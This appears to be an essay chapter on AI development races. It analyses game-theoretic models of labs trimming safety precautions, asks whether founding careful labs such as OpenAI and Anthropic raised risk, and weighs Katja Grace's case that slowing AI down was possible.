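Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This is fairly plausible for 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be or which method would work. The teams are then in identical positions, so they choose the same *s* and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so this raises the team's expected payoff by ε × *s* × *e*/µ. The trim also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*). If that comes to more than 1, they take full precautions.

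If µ = 1 and enmity is at its maximum, *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With three teams it is 67 percent, and with five, 80 percent. The danger rises because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from the risks it adds.

The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5. The formulas come from Armstrong and colleagues, who considered three possibilities for what the teams know.

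| What each team knows | Maximum capability µ | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 5 | 3% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 5 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

In this model, adding a team almost always raises the danger. An extra team lowers the danger only when skill matters a lot and each team knows its own skill but nobody else's. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. Ignorance about skill is always at least as safe as knowledge of it, so if the model is right, laboratories may add to the danger by publishing benchmark scores on the day they release an AI system.

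OpenAI's founding fits the dangerous part of the table quite well. It added a team, and its founders feared that Hassabis would become a dictator, which puts their enmity close to 1. A firm worried only about losing sales would probably have felt less enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model by having firms promise to share their winnings. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns could have had a similar effect if its rivals had seen the nonprofit as a way of sharing with them.

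### A more careful newcomer

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would object that their teams were supposed to be more careful than the others. All teams in the model are alike, but its assumptions can be used to work out what happens if one team always takes full precautions. With µ = 1, *e* = 1 and nobody knowing anyone's capability, two ordinary teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster. Adding a careful third team leaves the chance at about 50 percent, because the newcomer wins less than 4 percent of the time and the other two cut their safety slightly in response to the extra competition. If instead one of the original two becomes fully careful and nobody joins, the chance falls to about 12 percent.

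Adding a careful team can even make disaster more likely. At an enmity of 0.5, the two ordinary teams would take full precautions if they were the only ones racing. Adding the careful third team raises the chance of disaster from zero to about 12 percent, because each ordinary team is then less likely to win and has less to lose by skimping on precautions.

On these assumptions, believers do more good by making an existing firm careful than by founding a careful rival. But those who joined Google, Microsoft and Meta mostly could not change the firm, which is the best excuse for founding a new one. The calculation also assumes the newcomer has only average skill. Amodei's theory depends on Anthropic being among the leaders, because a leader would win more often and its rivals might copy it.

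*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives an example in which a careful developer competes with one that puts everything into speed, and half of the careful developer's safety work also helps its rival. Unsafe AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the careful developer puts everything into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 percent to zero. In the example, it should still do so, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, but this example gives it no reason to build frontier models as well, unless the research needs them.

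*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds to the worry about latecomers. Players in the experiment could choose unsafe development, which was faster but risky, and they became more likely to choose it once their opponent had done so. Once the experimenters controlled for the state of the race, players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. New laboratories face this pressure from the beginning because they start behind. OpenAI was behind in 2018, when Musk wrote that it was certain to fail against Google.

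Models differ on whether fear of a disaster can slow developers down. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer that skips precautions, which gives it a selfish reason to take care. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike. A developer that expects its rival to press on therefore expects to suffer the catastrophe whatever it does, so it races no matter how bad the outcome would be.

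Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a more hopeful result from a model in which firms can observe and respond to each other. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances steadily at less than a firm's top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium if this risk is low, and pacing, in which the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up, is the only one if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

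Suppose, for illustration, that racing would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, while keeping pace with safety, which advances at half the top speed, would raise them by 10 percent. Both firms would then do better to pace together if racing carried a risk of disaster above roughly 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about profit, but note that pacing gets easier if a firm also cares about the harm to everybody else. That is a good theoretical reason to want believers in charge. But pacing gets harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, as they now do.

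### Three worlds to compare

If there had been no believers anywhere, there would have been no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Large language models would still have come, because the transformer was public and bigger models worked better, but they would have come later, perhaps by a few years, and with more attention to search and office software than to AGI. The evidence for this is that Google between 2017 and 2022, and Microsoft before 2019, were improving products with neural networks but were in no hurry. Believers would also have appeared before long, since good language models would have persuaded people that AGI was possible.

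Removing the believers from just one firm would usually have changed little, judging by Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon's spending rose almost as fast as Meta's while the leaders of Amazon's AGI group were leaving. Without DeepMind, Google would probably still have answered ChatGPT, using Google Brain's researchers. But one firm's believers can affect another firm more than their own. If Google had not bought DeepMind, Musk might not have helped to found OpenAI. Without Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders would not have heard the rumour that made them rush ChatGPT out, and other firms would not have had the first safety framework to copy in their own policies.

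In the third scenario, the believers exist but stay outside the firms, as Yudkowsky did. In April 2022 he announced that his institute's new strategy was "Death With Dignity", and put humanity's chance of survival at zero, according to TIME (2023). The following March he called for a complete halt to the development of powerful AI, with treaties that would let governments bomb a rogue data centre. Bostrom and Grace also worked outside the firms, as has Daniel Kokotajlo since he left OpenAI.

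Had believers stayed outside the labs, the scaling laws and GPT-3 would probably have come later, because future founders of Anthropic pushed for both. Safety researchers would have had less to study, and fewer of the people building AI would have understood the danger. The outsiders would have been freer to speak, without the shares that made OpenAI's staff keep quiet. But a believer who stays outside does not necessarily slow anything down. If Altman is even partly right, Yudkowsky sped up AGI without ever working for a lab, by convincing ambitious people that it was possible and would matter more than anything else.

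### Was slowing down ever possible?

All of these comparisons assume that firms would build the technology sooner or later. Grace's essay, published three weeks after ChatGPT's release, challenges that assumption. She observes that people worried about AI would consider designing a godlike machine of perfect goodness, but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. Some of the reasons she heard were personal. People had friends in the laboratories, found the work fascinating, or hoped that AI would come in time to extend their own lives.

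Her evidence is that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries that never signed a treaty on the subject have mostly avoided cloning people or editing their genes, and a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Even without opposition, technologies can go undeveloped for a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

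Grace also denies that AI has to be an arms race. In her version of an arms race, building weapons costs one unit and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten, so building is always better. For AI, she adds a chance that any building destroys both players' ten units. If that chance is 50 percent, a player who builds alone loses 1 unit on average, and one who builds alongside a rival loses 6. A player who holds back loses 10 if the other builds and nothing if the other also holds back. So each player does best by making the same choice as the other.

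With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of doom is under 45 percent and never build if it is over 90 percent. She says the numbers are invented and that extinction would be far worse than a loss of ten. If the loss is 100, the lower threshold falls to about 8 percent, within the 5 to 10 percent she reports as the typical AI researcher's estimate of the risk. So a player who accepts that estimate might sensibly hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

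She thinks that even a short delay could be very valuable, since it gives researchers and governments time to act and public opinion time to change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports her, arguing that racing leaves safety researchers less time to learn from systems at each level of ability before more dangerous ones replace them.

The strongest answer to Grace uses her own game, in which each player acts on its own estimate of the danger, so the pace depends on whoever is least worried. LeCun, a chief scientist with a very large budget, thought the idea of AI taking over was preposterous. AI also differs from cloning, since a country that broke ranks and cloned people would gain very little for decades, whereas one that pulled ahead in AI might have better weapons and a richer economy within a year or two. Its rivals would also find it hard to check whether it had really stopped developing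 AI. Christiano adds that holding back now may make progress more abrupt later, because people underestimate AI for longer and spending then grows faster from a lower level.

This answer shows that one laboratory could not have stopped the race by holding back. It is a weaker excuse for believers who, in Grace's experience, had ruled the idea out before thinking about it. They were well placed to warn governments early, and several chose to compete.

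Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring a decent slowdown. September 2026 was a partial test, since Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. But President Trump complained of "very negative forces" that were exaggerating the concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. In July, outside experts had told Nolan that the laboratories wanted a neutral, government-backed check that everybody was slowing down. By the end of November, the main result was that Anthropic had postponed one training run.
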